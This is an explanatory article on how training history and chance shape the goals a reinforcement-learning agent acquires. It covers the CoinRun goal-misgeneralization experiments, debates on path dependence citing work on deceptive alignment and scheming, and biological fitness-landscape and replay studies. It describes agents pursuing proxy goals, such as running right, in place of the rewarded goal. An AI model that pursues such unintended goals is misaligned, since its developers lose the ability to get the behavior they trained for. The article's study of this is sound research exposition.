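# How far training history determines the goals a trained agent ends up with

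## Why the same reward can produce different goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The score is called the reward. Several different goals can earn an agent the same reward in every situation it meets during training, so the reward alone does not determine which of them the agent acquires. A goal here means whatever an agent's choices reliably steer towards, with no implication of inner experience. The task and the agent's design may allow only one outcome. If they allow several, the outcome may depend on chance, or earlier training may make some outcomes more likely than others. Evolutionary biologists have long debated the same influences on living things and now have experiments that measure them.

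The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. After the agents had become good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

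Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues formalize the difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the path comes from something pursuing a reward function, and the second is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average, its path is more probable under the first explanation than under the second (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)). In a grid world small enough to compute both, the goal-directed explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led to where the goal used to be, and about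 0.07 for paths typical of an agent that had only memorized a route.

### Why training did not separate the two goals

The agent is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible action. This mapping from situations to actions is its policy. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, lowering the loss makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

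In the CoinRun training levels, running right and fetching the coin lead to the same place and the same 10 points. Both are reward-fitting behaviors, meaning that they earn close to the maximum in training, so differences in reward can't lead an update to favor one over the other. Which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues suspect that "move right" was simply easier to learn. A second experiment shows such a bias where position plays no role. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the reward had not favored color over shape.

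The CoinRun agents could have learned either "move right" or "go to the wall", since both fit the training levels equally well. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it. The training method also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and whose estimates guide updates to the policy. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it, so the same reward had produced one proxy in the policy, moving right, and another in the critic, reaching the wall.

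In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a general condition under which training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal instead of the true one. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and an agent can earn at most 1 in each level. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. In practice, training stops short of the optimum. If it can return any policy within ε of the optimum, and α ≤ ε, it may return one that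 pursues only the proxy.

The theorem establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. In practice, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more reliably, even though ignoring it would have reduced their reward by at most about 2%. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce agents that collected it anywhere.

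### Path dependence and its two extremes

The CoinRun agents learned a single task, but today's leading AI systems go through several stages of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists these as pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large body of raw data such as text; fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples; and then reinforcement learning, on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage starts from the previous one's weights. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so researchers can repeat a run with the same random choices or with different ones.

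*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details and dynamics of its training, and describes two extremes. Its unit of analysis is the circuit, a group of connected weights that carries out one identifiable part of the computation.

With maximum path dependence, the outcome depends on which circuits form early, and these vary from run to run. Later training builds on these circuits and never deletes them, so the model's broad character halfway through training is a good guide to its final character. Predicting which of two possible final models is more likely requires reasoning through the order in which the network learns things. With minimum path dependence, training runs produce similar models regardless of that order. Late training often replaces the early circuits with better ones, and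 a model's broad character may change drastically near the end.

Early differences between training runs can determine the final model or disappear by the end of training. Suppose that feature A makes feature C easy to learn, that B does the same for D, and that C and D exclude each other. A small early change in favor of A or B then decides the final model. But if a component E arises late and removes both C and D, the difference between runs would look stable halfway through training and be gone by the end.

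Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about whether high or low path dependence is closer to the truth. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence while calling the two cases ends of a continuum. Part of the evidence was grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic goes a long time without finding the general rule and then settles on an exact algorithm. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith finds this inconclusive because, even if every run arrives at the same algorithm, having to build it piece by piece may have determined which algorithm that was.

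Carlsmith's larger complaint is that the term "path dependence" covers too much. Hebbar and Hubinger use it for eight properties, from variance across seeds to the survival of circuits, and acknowledge that the correlation among them is a hypothesis. Carlsmith would rather ask separately whether a different random initialization would change the result, whether a slightly different training process would, and whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model step by step.

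An exchange in the comments under Hebbar and Hubinger's post shows why the distinction is useful. One commenter trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The penalty continued to affect the network's boundary between classes for at least 5,000 more steps. The commenter argued that almost every random start might lead to one end state, while a simple early nudge leads to another. A second commenter agreed that such nudges probably work but would not call this path dependence, because the path made no difference in ordinary runs. They disagreed about what the term covers, and biologists use two terms instead of one.

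### Necessity, chance and history

In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) define chance as the possibility of several outcomes from the same starting point. Contingency, called history below, means that the probabilities of those outcomes change with the starting point or with later conditions. Necessity means that every repeat from every starting point produces the same outcome. For a trained agent, let P(g | h) be the probability that training ends in goal g given history h. Chance is present if, for a given h, more than one goal has a probability above zero. History has an effect if P(g | h) differs between histories. Necessity holds if a single goal has probability one for every h.

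Imagined variants of CoinRun make this concrete:

- **Necessity:** every agent ends up running right, whether it starts untrained or has already learned some other game.
- **Chance:** ten untrained agents get the same levels with ten different seeds, and seven end up running right while three go for the coin.
- **History:** agents that once learned to gather scattered coins still go for the coin after training on the standard levels, while agents without that past run right.

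Chance and training history can both affect which goal an agent learns. For example, earlier training could raise the probability of a particular goal from three in ten to nine in ten, which still leaves the outcome partly to chance. Hebbar and Hubinger's definition of path dependence includes both effects.

The real CoinRun experiment provides evidence only about the role of chance. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior across several seeds, which suggests that chance had little effect. But they did not vary what the agents had learned beforehand, so the result is equally compatible with necessity and with a strong effect of history. Distinguishing between the two would require repeated runs from each of several starting points.

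### Performance, structure and behavior

How much training history matters also depends on which feature of the final model one compares. Two runs may reach similar training performance but produce models with different internal structures. The models may also match on both, as far as anyone has measured, and still behave differently in situations unlike those they trained on. One commenter on path dependence guessed that it is low for loss and "moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours".

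Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compares the accuracy and internal activations of small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The networks were trained in pairs that began with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then received exactly the same final training on all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal activations still differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, and they disagreed on about 3% of the test images. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 updates of shared training, the difference in activations was 0.190, so it had not faded.

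It is less clear how much such a difference matters. When Mutlu trained simple new classifiers on the frozen activations, with 500 examples per digit, the results for the two histories were within half a percentage point of each other. The information was all there, but arranged differently. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for networks that reached a similar loss by grokking or by ordinary steady learning. Both kinds learned the same features, but in one regime of steady training the researchers could compress the network 25-fold, five times as much as the grokked one. Neither experiment tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs.

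*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The paper reports stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behavior, on models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models with matching held-out scores performed differently on these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of illness from health records. If the training data had rewarded the wrong thing, every model should have shown the same defect. The CoinRun agents did share a defect, even though an agent that sought the coin would have scored just as well in training. In that case, the inductive bias seems to have been strong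 enough to outweigh the effect of the seed.

Identifying which goal an agent has acquired requires looking at its behavior outside the training distribution, because the candidate goals all earn the same reward in training. The agent's internal structure is at best indirect evidence, since different structures may support the same choices. Brown and Young therefore infer goals from choices. They put a trained agent in a maze with two objects that were never paired in training and count which one it reaches first over 100 episodes. This method can only distinguish between goals that lead to different choices in the tests. For example, "move right" and "go to the wall" were the same goal for all practical purposes until someone made the wall permeable.

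### What fitness landscapes offer

Evolutionary biologists picture their version of this problem as a fitness landscape, a map where each location is a genotype and its height is that genotype's fitness. A local peak is a genotype fitter than all those one mutation away. In *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) review experiments that measure such landscapes directly. One experiment measured more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme and found many local peaks, yet many uphill routes still led to the highest. From such results, they infer that having many local peaks may do less to trap populations than to make their evolution unpredictable, because random early steps send different populations to different peaks.

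This resembles the CoinRun problem, with weights in place of genotypes and reward in place of fitness. Many solutions score about the same, so selecting on the score cannot determine which one results. Biologists can also replay evolution from chosen starting points under fixed conditions, which is necessary for testing the effect of history.

In evolution, mutations arise whether or not they help, while gradient descent computes a direction of improvement. Some researchers also argue that gradient descent can generally find a path from a worse solution to a better one, because it searches a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. If so, the order of learning would hardly matter. Carlsmith replies that evolution presumably searches a space of many dimensions too, yet the need to build organisms incrementally still seems to have kept it from reaching some designs, perhaps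 including wheels.

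## How interactions between changes make history matter

Earlier changes can affect where an evolving population ends up only if they alter the effects of later ones. A mutation's effect on fitness often depends on which others are already present, which biologists call epistasis. Without epistasis, each mutation would have the same effect whichever others were present, and all populations facing the same conditions would eventually collect the same helpful mutations, whatever the order. The strength and arrangement of these interactions determine how many endpoints evolution has and how far the starting point limits which ones a population can reach. A neural network would be in a similar position if learning one thing changed how much it gained from learning another.

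### Wright's landscape

Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932 and worried that a population could get stuck on a low peak. Natural selection favors only steps that increase fitness, so it cannot lead a population down through a valley to a higher peak. As Srivastava, Bank and colleagues recount in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), Wright argued that populations needed other forces to cross valleys, such as migration or genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations.

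Wright drew hills on a surface, but a genotype space has one dimension for every site that can mutate. N sites with two possible states each give 2^N genotypes, each with N neighbors that differ from it at a single site. The usual model of evolution on such a landscape is an adaptive walk, in which the whole population shares one genotype until a helpful mutation appears and spreads to everyone. This repeats until the population reaches a local peak.

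A random adaptive walk is equally likely to move to any fitter neighbor, while a greedy walk always moves to the fittest one. Greedy walks from the same genotype always end at the same peak, so their outcomes can differ only if their starting points do. The outcome of a random walk also depends on chance. Gradient descent resembles a greedy walk in following the steepest local improvement, but the random seed introduces chance.

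### How two changes can combine

The table shows four ways two mutations can combine. Lowercase letters stand for the original state of each site and capitals for the mutated state.

| Interaction | ab | Ab | aB | AB | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (additive effects) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | One peak, reachable in either order |
| Magnitude epistasis | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.15 | One peak, but the second change helps less |
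| Sign epistasis | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.2 | One peak, reachable only by way of Ab |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Two peaks, Ab and aB |

In magnitude epistasis, other mutations change the size of a mutation's effect but not whether it is helpful or harmful. In sign epistasis, at least one mutation switches between helpful and harmful. In the third row, B lowers fitness by 0.05 on its own but raises it by 0.1 once A is present. This restricts the order in which the mutations can spread but doesn't change the final combination.

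In the last row, each mutation switches from helpful to harmful once the other is present. Either one alone raises fitness from 1.0 to 1.1, but adding the second lowers it to 0.9. A population that acquires A first therefore stays at Ab, and one that acquires B first stays at aB. The two peaks are equally high, so selection favors neither. If both mutations are equally likely to appear first, half of all populations will end at each peak.

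For populations that start at ab, chance alone determines which peak they reach. Now suppose some populations already carry A because it helped them in an earlier environment. They are already on a peak and will stay there, so their history determines where they end up. This would be true even if aB had a fitness of 1.2.

The direction of epistasis matters more than its amount. One can measure epistasis as f(AB) − f(Ab) − f(aB) + f(ab), where f is fitness. This gives −0.3 for the last row. If AB had a fitness of 1.5 instead of 0.9, the result would be +0.3, an equally large departure from additivity, but AB would be the only peak.

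### Why several peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis

A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. We can see why by considering two peaks in a landscape where each site has two states, every mutation is reversible and no two genotypes are equally fit. Many routes of single mutations connect the peaks, and we choose the one whose lowest point is highest.

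That lowest point, m, has two neighbors on the route, p and q. Both are fitter than m, and each differs from it by one change, at a different site. A fourth genotype, r, has both changes, so the route could go through r instead of m. If r were fitter than m, this would raise the route's lowest point, which is already as high as possible. So r must be less fit than m. Either change is therefore helpful from m, but once one has happened, the other is harmful, as in the last row of the table.

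Poelwijk and colleagues proved the general result in 2011. According to Srivastava and colleagues, later work showed that a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis.

*A picture guide to cancer progression and monotonic accumulation models* (2023) points out that reversibility matters. Suppose that ab has a fitness of 1.0, Ab 1.2, aB 1.1 and AB 1.15. If mutations are reversible, Ab is the only peak, since a population at AB can improve by losing B. If they are irreversible, a population that happens to acquire B first will go on to AB and stay there. Irreversible change can therefore make the outcome depend on early steps without any reciprocal sign epistasis. Change is also irreversible in Hebbar and Hubinger's picture of maximum path dependence, where later training never deletes the circuits that formed early.

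Reciprocal sign epistasis is necessary for a landscape to have several peaks, but it does not guarantee them. A third mutation may remove the conflict between A and B, so that a population at Ab can acquire that mutation and then add B. With enough sites, a landscape can have a single peak even if almost every pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis in almost any genotype. A few conflicts between pairs of changes are therefore weak evidence that a landscape has many endpoints.

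### Counting the peaks

In Stuart Kauffman's NK model, the number of peaks grows as sites interact more. *Analysis of statistical correlations between properties of adaptive walks in fitness landscapes* (Reia and Campos, 2020) uses a version in which a genotype has N sites with two states each. Each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other sites chosen at random. For each of the 2^(K+1) combinations of these states, the contribution is a random number between 0 and 1. The genotype's fitness is the average of its N contributions.

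With K = 0, the sites do not interact and there is one peak. Increasing K generally adds peaks. At the maximum, K = N − 1, every site depends on all the others. A single mutation then replaces every contribution with a new random number, so a genotype's fitness provides no information about its neighbors' fitness.

For a fully random landscape, the expected number of peaks is easy to derive:

1. Draw a fitness for every genotype independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability.
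2. A genotype is a peak if it is the fittest of a group of N + 1, made up of itself and its N neighbors. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability is 1/(N + 1).
3. Add up this probability over all 2^N genotypes. The expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1).

With 10 sites, the expected number of peaks is 1,024/11, or about 93, and with 20 sites it is almost 50,000. Two neighbors cannot both be peaks, but this does not affect the result, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. The shape of the fitness distribution does not matter either. However, the calculation assumes that each genotype's fitness is independent of the others, and in real landscapes genotypes that differ by one mutation usually have related fitnesses.

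Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, cover the range between additive and fully random landscapes. They describe a landscape by γ, the correlation between a mutation's effect in one genotype and its effect in a neighboring genotype. It is 1 when effects are additive and 0 when fitness is fully random. If no site is special and many small interactions combine to give normally distributed fitnesses, the expected number of peaks is

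2^N ∫ φ(x) Φ(x√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all x. At γ = 0, the integral is 1/(N + 1), which recovers the earlier formula. At γ = 1, it is 1/2^N, which leaves one peak. For 10 sites and γ = 0.5, the formula gives about 27.

The number of peaks also depends on how the interactions are arranged. If 10 sites form five separate pairs, each with the fitness effects in the last row of the table above, then each pair has two solutions and there are 2^5 = 32 peaks. If only one pair interacts this way and the other eight sites are additive, there are two peaks. Ghafari and colleagues find that, with the average amount of epistasis held fixed, grouping interactions into separate blocks somewhat increases the number of peaks, while confining them to a small share of the sites sharply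 reduces it. If training works similarly, the number of possible outcomes would depend heavily on whether conflicts are spread throughout the network or confined to a few choices.

### Peaks in measured landscapes

Early experiments measured every combination of a few mutations. Srivastava and colleagues describe one from 2006, in which Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but every step increased resistance in only 18 of them.

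Small samples of mutations can make a fitness landscape look more rugged than it is. Lobkovsky and Koonin explain in *Replaying the Tape of Life* (2012) that researchers tend to choose mutations that already appear important, so they explore an unrepresentative part of the landscape. A mutation at a site they left out might provide a way around a fitness valley.

Later studies measure many thousands of variants. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) examined TetR, a protein that switches off genes by attaching to a short stretch of DNA. They varied eight positions in this stretch, each of which can hold any of four DNA letters, giving 65,536 variants. They placed each variant next to a gene that makes bacteria glow green, so cells glowed less when TetR attached more strongly. They then sorted the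 cells by brightness and sequenced the DNA in each group.

Height on this landscape is the strength of repression, which the researchers use as a stand-in for fitness. They consider this most realistic where the antibiotic that TetR responds to is rarely present. After strict quality checks, the landscape contained 17,765 variants, of which 2,092 were peaks. When the researchers shuffled the measured strengths at random among the same variants, removing any relation between neighbors, there were 2,721 peaks on average. The real landscape had only about 23% fewer peaks than that.

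*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) applies the same approach to CRP, Fis and IHF, proteins that each control many genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. In the table below, a high peak is one that regulates more strongly than a naturally occurring reference site. The last column gives the share of simulated adaptive walks that ended at a high peak.

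| Protein | Variants analyzed | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling | High peaks, share of all peaks | Walks ending at a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 2,721 | 2.8% | 20% |
| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 | 7.4% | 15% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 | 8.1% | 13% |

These three landscapes have nearly the same number of peaks as random ones. The count for IHF is slightly above its shuffled average, but by less than one standard deviation.

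### Does incomplete sampling inflate the count?

The TetR landscape covers only 27% of the possible variants. In a complete landscape, each variant would have 24 neighbors, because each of the eight positions could change to any of three other letters. On average, data exist for only about a third of these neighbors. A missing neighbor can make a variant look like a peak when it isn't, but any measured variant that is a real peak will still look like one.

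On a random landscape where every variant has all 24 neighbors, one variant in 25, or 4%, would be a peak. On the shuffled TetR landscapes, which have the same gaps as the real one, missing neighbors raise the share to about 15%. The real landscape's 12% must therefore be far too high an estimate for the complete landscape, unless the complete landscape is much more rugged than a random one.

Westmann and colleagues respond that the gaps are not concentrated around strong or weak variants. The fraction of a variant's neighbors that they measured is almost uncorrelated with its strength (R = −0.05), and the same is true among peaks. This makes the gaps less likely to distort the comparison between high and low peaks, but it does not correct the inflated share.

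The comparison with shuffled data is more useful, since both counts come from data with the same gaps. But the gaps also make the two counts more similar. If each variant had only one measured neighbor, for example, about half of all variants would be peaks on any landscape. So the true difference from a random landscape is probably larger than 23%. The same caution applies to the three *E. coli* regulators, whose landscapes lack data for between a third and half of all variants.

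Pairs of mutations give stronger evidence of ruggedness, because testing a pair for epistasis requires measuring only four variants. In the TetR landscape, 30% of pairs show reciprocal sign epistasis. The expected share on a fully random landscape is one third, because any of the other three variants is equally likely to be the second fittest, and only one of them differs from the fittest by both mutations. Reported shares for well-studied proteins are 8–22%.

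Measurement error can also create false peaks. When the researchers treated differences within the experimental noise as ties, the landscape became smoother and the share of walks that reached high peaks rose to between 25% and 37%. The TetR landscape is rugged, but the count of 2,092 peaks comes from one incomplete and noisy dataset.

### Rugged landscapes can still be navigable

Biologists call a landscape navigable if evolving populations can easily reach high fitness on it, although they have no agreed way to measure this. To test whether the TetR landscape is navigable despite its many peaks, Westmann and colleagues simulated 1,000 random adaptive walks from each of 15,671 non-peak variants. About 20% of the walks ended at one of the 58 high peaks, even though these made up less than 3% of all peaks.

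High peaks were easier to reach because uphill routes led to them from more genotypes. The set of genotypes with an uphill route to a peak is its adaptive basin, which is different from a basin in a neural network's loss landscape. The median high peak's basin contained 8% of the variants, compared with 1.7% for the median low peak. These basins overlap, so a population can often reach several high peaks from the same starting point.

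In the simulations, both chance and history affected where populations ended up. Of the starting variants, 58% led to two or more high peaks in different walks, so chance determined which one a population reached. Another 15% led to exactly one high peak. The remaining 27% never led to one in 1,000 attempts, so populations that started from those variants were unlikely to reach a high peak.

The starting point mattered even more on the landscapes of the three *E. coli* regulators. In the CRP simulations, only 28.6% of starting variants led to any high peak. Those variants led to a median of four different high peaks, some much more common than others. The starting point therefore largely determined whether evolution could reach a high peak, while the choice among reachable peaks was largely due to chance. Westmann and colleagues found that walks on all three landscapes ended at high peaks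 almost three times as often as on shuffled versions. For IHF, this held even though shuffling hardly changed the number of peaks, so the peak count alone is a poor guide to where evolution will lead.

Genetic drift made some difference, as Wright expected. For simulated populations of 100 individuals, small enough for harmful mutations to sometimes spread by chance, the share reaching high peaks on the CRP landscape rose from 10% to 18%. But on the TetR landscape, the share was 20% for populations of both 100 and 100 million.

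The best-known landscape that is both rugged and navigable, reviewed by Li and colleagues, covers more than 260,000 variants of DHFR, an enzyme *E. coli* needs to grow. Papkou and colleagues mapped it in the presence of an antibiotic that blocks the enzyme. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, reports that only 6.8% of the variants were viable. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the high peaks essentially share one very large adaptive basin. A population that starts anywhere in this basin can therefore reach any of these peaks. Its starting point doesn't guarantee that it will reach a particular one, though it may make some more likely than others.

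Reia and Campos studied two other proteins, starting from each one's natural sequence. In a set of 640 variants of Hsp90, a yeast protein, uphill routes led from the natural sequence to all six peaks. In a set of 160,000 variants of GB1, a bacterial protein, such routes led to only 12 of the 30 peaks. Of the other 18, 15 were less fit than the natural sequence, and three were fitter but still out of reach. How much a starting point limits the possible endpoints therefore depends on the landscape.

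A large basin does not guarantee that populations will often reach the peak. Even on fully random landscapes with many sites and four possible states per site, the average peak's basin contains about 53% of all genotypes. These basins overlap so much that most populations inside any one of them end up at a different peak. Papkou and colleagues suggested that large basins explain why populations reach high DHFR peaks so often. A numerical study by Li and Zhang (2025), which Srivastava and colleagues discuss, found that higher peaks generally have larger basins, but this alone does not make them easy to reach.

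Low ruggedness also does not ensure that distant peaks are accessible. NK landscapes have relatively few peaks when each site interacts with only a few others, but some pairs of sites conflict regardless of the rest of the genotype. With enough sites, these conflicts block almost every long uphill route, while fully random landscapes often leave one open. A conflict that no other change can resolve may therefore preserve the effects of history better than many conflicts that depend on context.

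Time can limit evolution too. In theory, every uphill route to a single peak may be too long for any population to complete. Srivastava and colleagues cite a constructed landscape with 120 sites on which a population gaining one mutation per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, but they show that a single peak does not guarantee identical outcomes within a limited time, and every training run has such a limit.

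### When early changes become hard to reverse

Epistasis can also make an early change hard to reverse. Suppose that ab and Ab both have a fitness of 1.0, aB has 0.9 and AB has 1.1. Mutation A has no effect on fitness when it first appears, and losing it would have no effect either. But once A is present, B becomes helpful and can spread. Losing A would then reduce fitness from 1.1 to 0.9. Biologists call it entrenchment when a later change makes an earlier one harmful to undo. B was also contingent on A, since B would have been harmful without it.

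Entrenchment requires only ordinary sign epistasis, so it can occur even when there is just one peak, as in this example. Entrenchment explains how something can persist after the conditions that produced it have gone. A goal could become entrenched similarly if an agent acquired it early, perhaps by chance, and later skills came to depend on it.

To test for entrenchment, researchers put an ancestral amino acid back into the modern version of a protein and check whether it does harm. Starr and colleagues (2018) did this for yeast Hsp90, using a reconstructed ancestor of the protein. Most of the ancestral amino acids they tested reduced fitness in the modern protein, although they had once been part of a working one, so the protein's history had made it difficult to go back.

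Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, question whether this happens without adaptation. They simulated neutral evolution, in which changes have so little effect on fitness that chance decides which ones spread. They used a Potts model, which scores a protein by adding up a preference for the amino acid at each site and a preference for each pair of amino acids at different sites. The total, φ, is a proxy for stability and function.

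Earlier simulations with such a model had found entrenchment even in neutral evolution. Schmelkin and colleagues noticed that the model came from more than 26,000 related sequences with very different functions, including receptors for hormones and for light, so it could allow changes that would not be neutral in any particular protein. In simulations that began with one receptor, as few as three changes took φ outside the range found in that receptor across vertebrates. The researchers added a rule that rejected any change that did this.

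With this rule, they found little entrenchment. They let the proteins evolve until, in a typical case, 52 of 268 sites differed from the ancestor. When they then reversed the changes one at a time, on average about 98% of the reversals kept φ within the neutral range. An earlier version of the work, *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis* (Schmelkin, Carnevale and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same group and uses the same method.

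The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single reversal rarely shifts φ by much relative to the width of the range. For one receptor, the range was 16 units wide and the largest shift was 6.4. But two other checks support the conclusion. Even when a protein started at the edge of its range, no more than 6% of reversals moved it outside. And making a change in the ancestor had a nearly equal and opposite effect to reversing it in the descendant, which would not be true if later changes had strongly altered that change's effect.

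The simulations and the Hsp90 experiment do not necessarily contradict each other. Starr and colleagues measured fitness in living yeast, in a protein whose real history may have included adaptation. Schmelkin and colleagues tested whether neutral evolution with interactions between pairs of sites is enough to cause strong entrenchment. If it is not, strong entrenchment may be a sign that selection favored something new, or that a protein's function or surroundings changed. Alternatively, the simulations may miss interactions among three or more sites, which Schmelkin and colleagues acknowledge could increase entrenchment.

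Most stages of AI training reward something new, so they are more like adaptation than neutral evolution. The weak entrenchment in these simulations is therefore little reason to think a network can easily lose what it learned first. The simulations more closely match training that continues after the reward stops rising, when a network may drift among solutions that score equally well.

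## Replay experiments that separate chance from history

Epistasis allows early changes to limit later ones. Biologists investigate how much this happens in practice with replay experiments, in which populations evolve repeatedly under the same conditions from chosen starting points. The name refers to Stephen Jay Gould's argument that replaying the tape of life would not give the same result.

### Why both kinds of repetition are necessary

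Suppose three agents start from different checkpoints and go through the same final training. Two end up going for the coin and the third runs right. Either the third agent's earlier training or its seed may be responsible, since another run from the same checkpoint might have gone for the coin. Ten runs from a single checkpoint, as in the CoinRun experiment, show the effect of chance but not of history.

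As Xie and colleagues point out, one run from each of several starting points can show that an outcome was not inevitable, but not whether the runs differed because of chance or history. Several runs from each starting point can separate the two. Runs from the same start can differ only by chance, so the variation among them measures the effect of chance. Any difference between starting points beyond that is the effect of history.

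### Six proteins and one kind of task

Xie and colleagues applied this design to the BCL-2 family, proteins that help regulate when animal cells self-destruct. Some members bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only BID. The researchers started with two human proteins and four reconstructed ancestors. Three of the six bound both partners, and the researchers selected for variants that still bound BID but no longer bound NOXA. The other three bound only BID, and the researchers selected for variants that gained the ability to bind NOXA.

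Each protein's gene was in a virus that infects bacteria. The virus could produce infectious offspring only if its protein bound the desired partner, and binding an unwanted partner interfered with this. Four replicates from each starting protein evolved for four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

All 24 populations evolved the binding that selection favored, so the functional outcome looked inevitable, but their protein sequences varied widely. Across the experiment, 100 new amino acid states reached a frequency above 5% in at least one population, and 73 of them did so in only one. Only four arose in more than one replicate and from more than one starting protein. Two populations with the same starting protein differed on average in 78% of the states they had acquired. For populations with different starting proteins but the same selection, the average difference was 92%.

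The researchers compared chance and history using genetic variance, the probability that two randomly drawn variants differ in state. Chance made the variance on average 30% higher among replicates from the same starting point than within a single population. History raised it by a further 80% among pooled replicates from different starting points. The two effects multiply, so together they increased the variance about 2.4-fold.

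History mattered more the further apart the starting proteins were, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. The two human proteins last shared an ancestor near the origin of animals. Over that distance, history increased the variance by about 100%, roughly three times the effect of chance. Even for the closest pairs of starting proteins, history had a larger effect than chance.

History mattered because of epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depended on the rest of the protein. The researchers took the mutations that had produced the new binding in one protein and put them into the other starting proteins that had faced the same selection. The mutations failed to produce the binding in 11 of 12 swaps, and the exception involved the two most similar proteins. Chance mattered because several sets of mutations could produce the same binding. One mutation appeared in all four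 populations that began with the human protein MCL-1, but it worked only alongside helper mutations that differed between populations.

Another test showed that history could also affect function. Two variants of human BCL-2 had evolved to bind both partners, as human MCL-1 does naturally. The researchers then selected for binding NOXA alone, a behavior that never arose in the family's natural history. Populations descended from MCL-1 evolved this behavior easily, but those descended from the two BCL-2 variants died out. Proteins with the same measured behavior therefore responded differently to the next round of selection, and two checkpoints that behave alike may likewise respond differently to further training.

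### Alike where they evolved, different elsewhere

Xie and colleagues mostly compared sequences, but the question about agents is how they behave in unfamiliar situations. The closest biological parallel comes from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) in Richard Lenski's laboratory. Its twelve populations of *E. coli* descend from one ancestor and have evolved separately in flasks where glucose limits their growth. After 2,000 generations, all twelve were much fitter than the ancestor, and by similar amounts.

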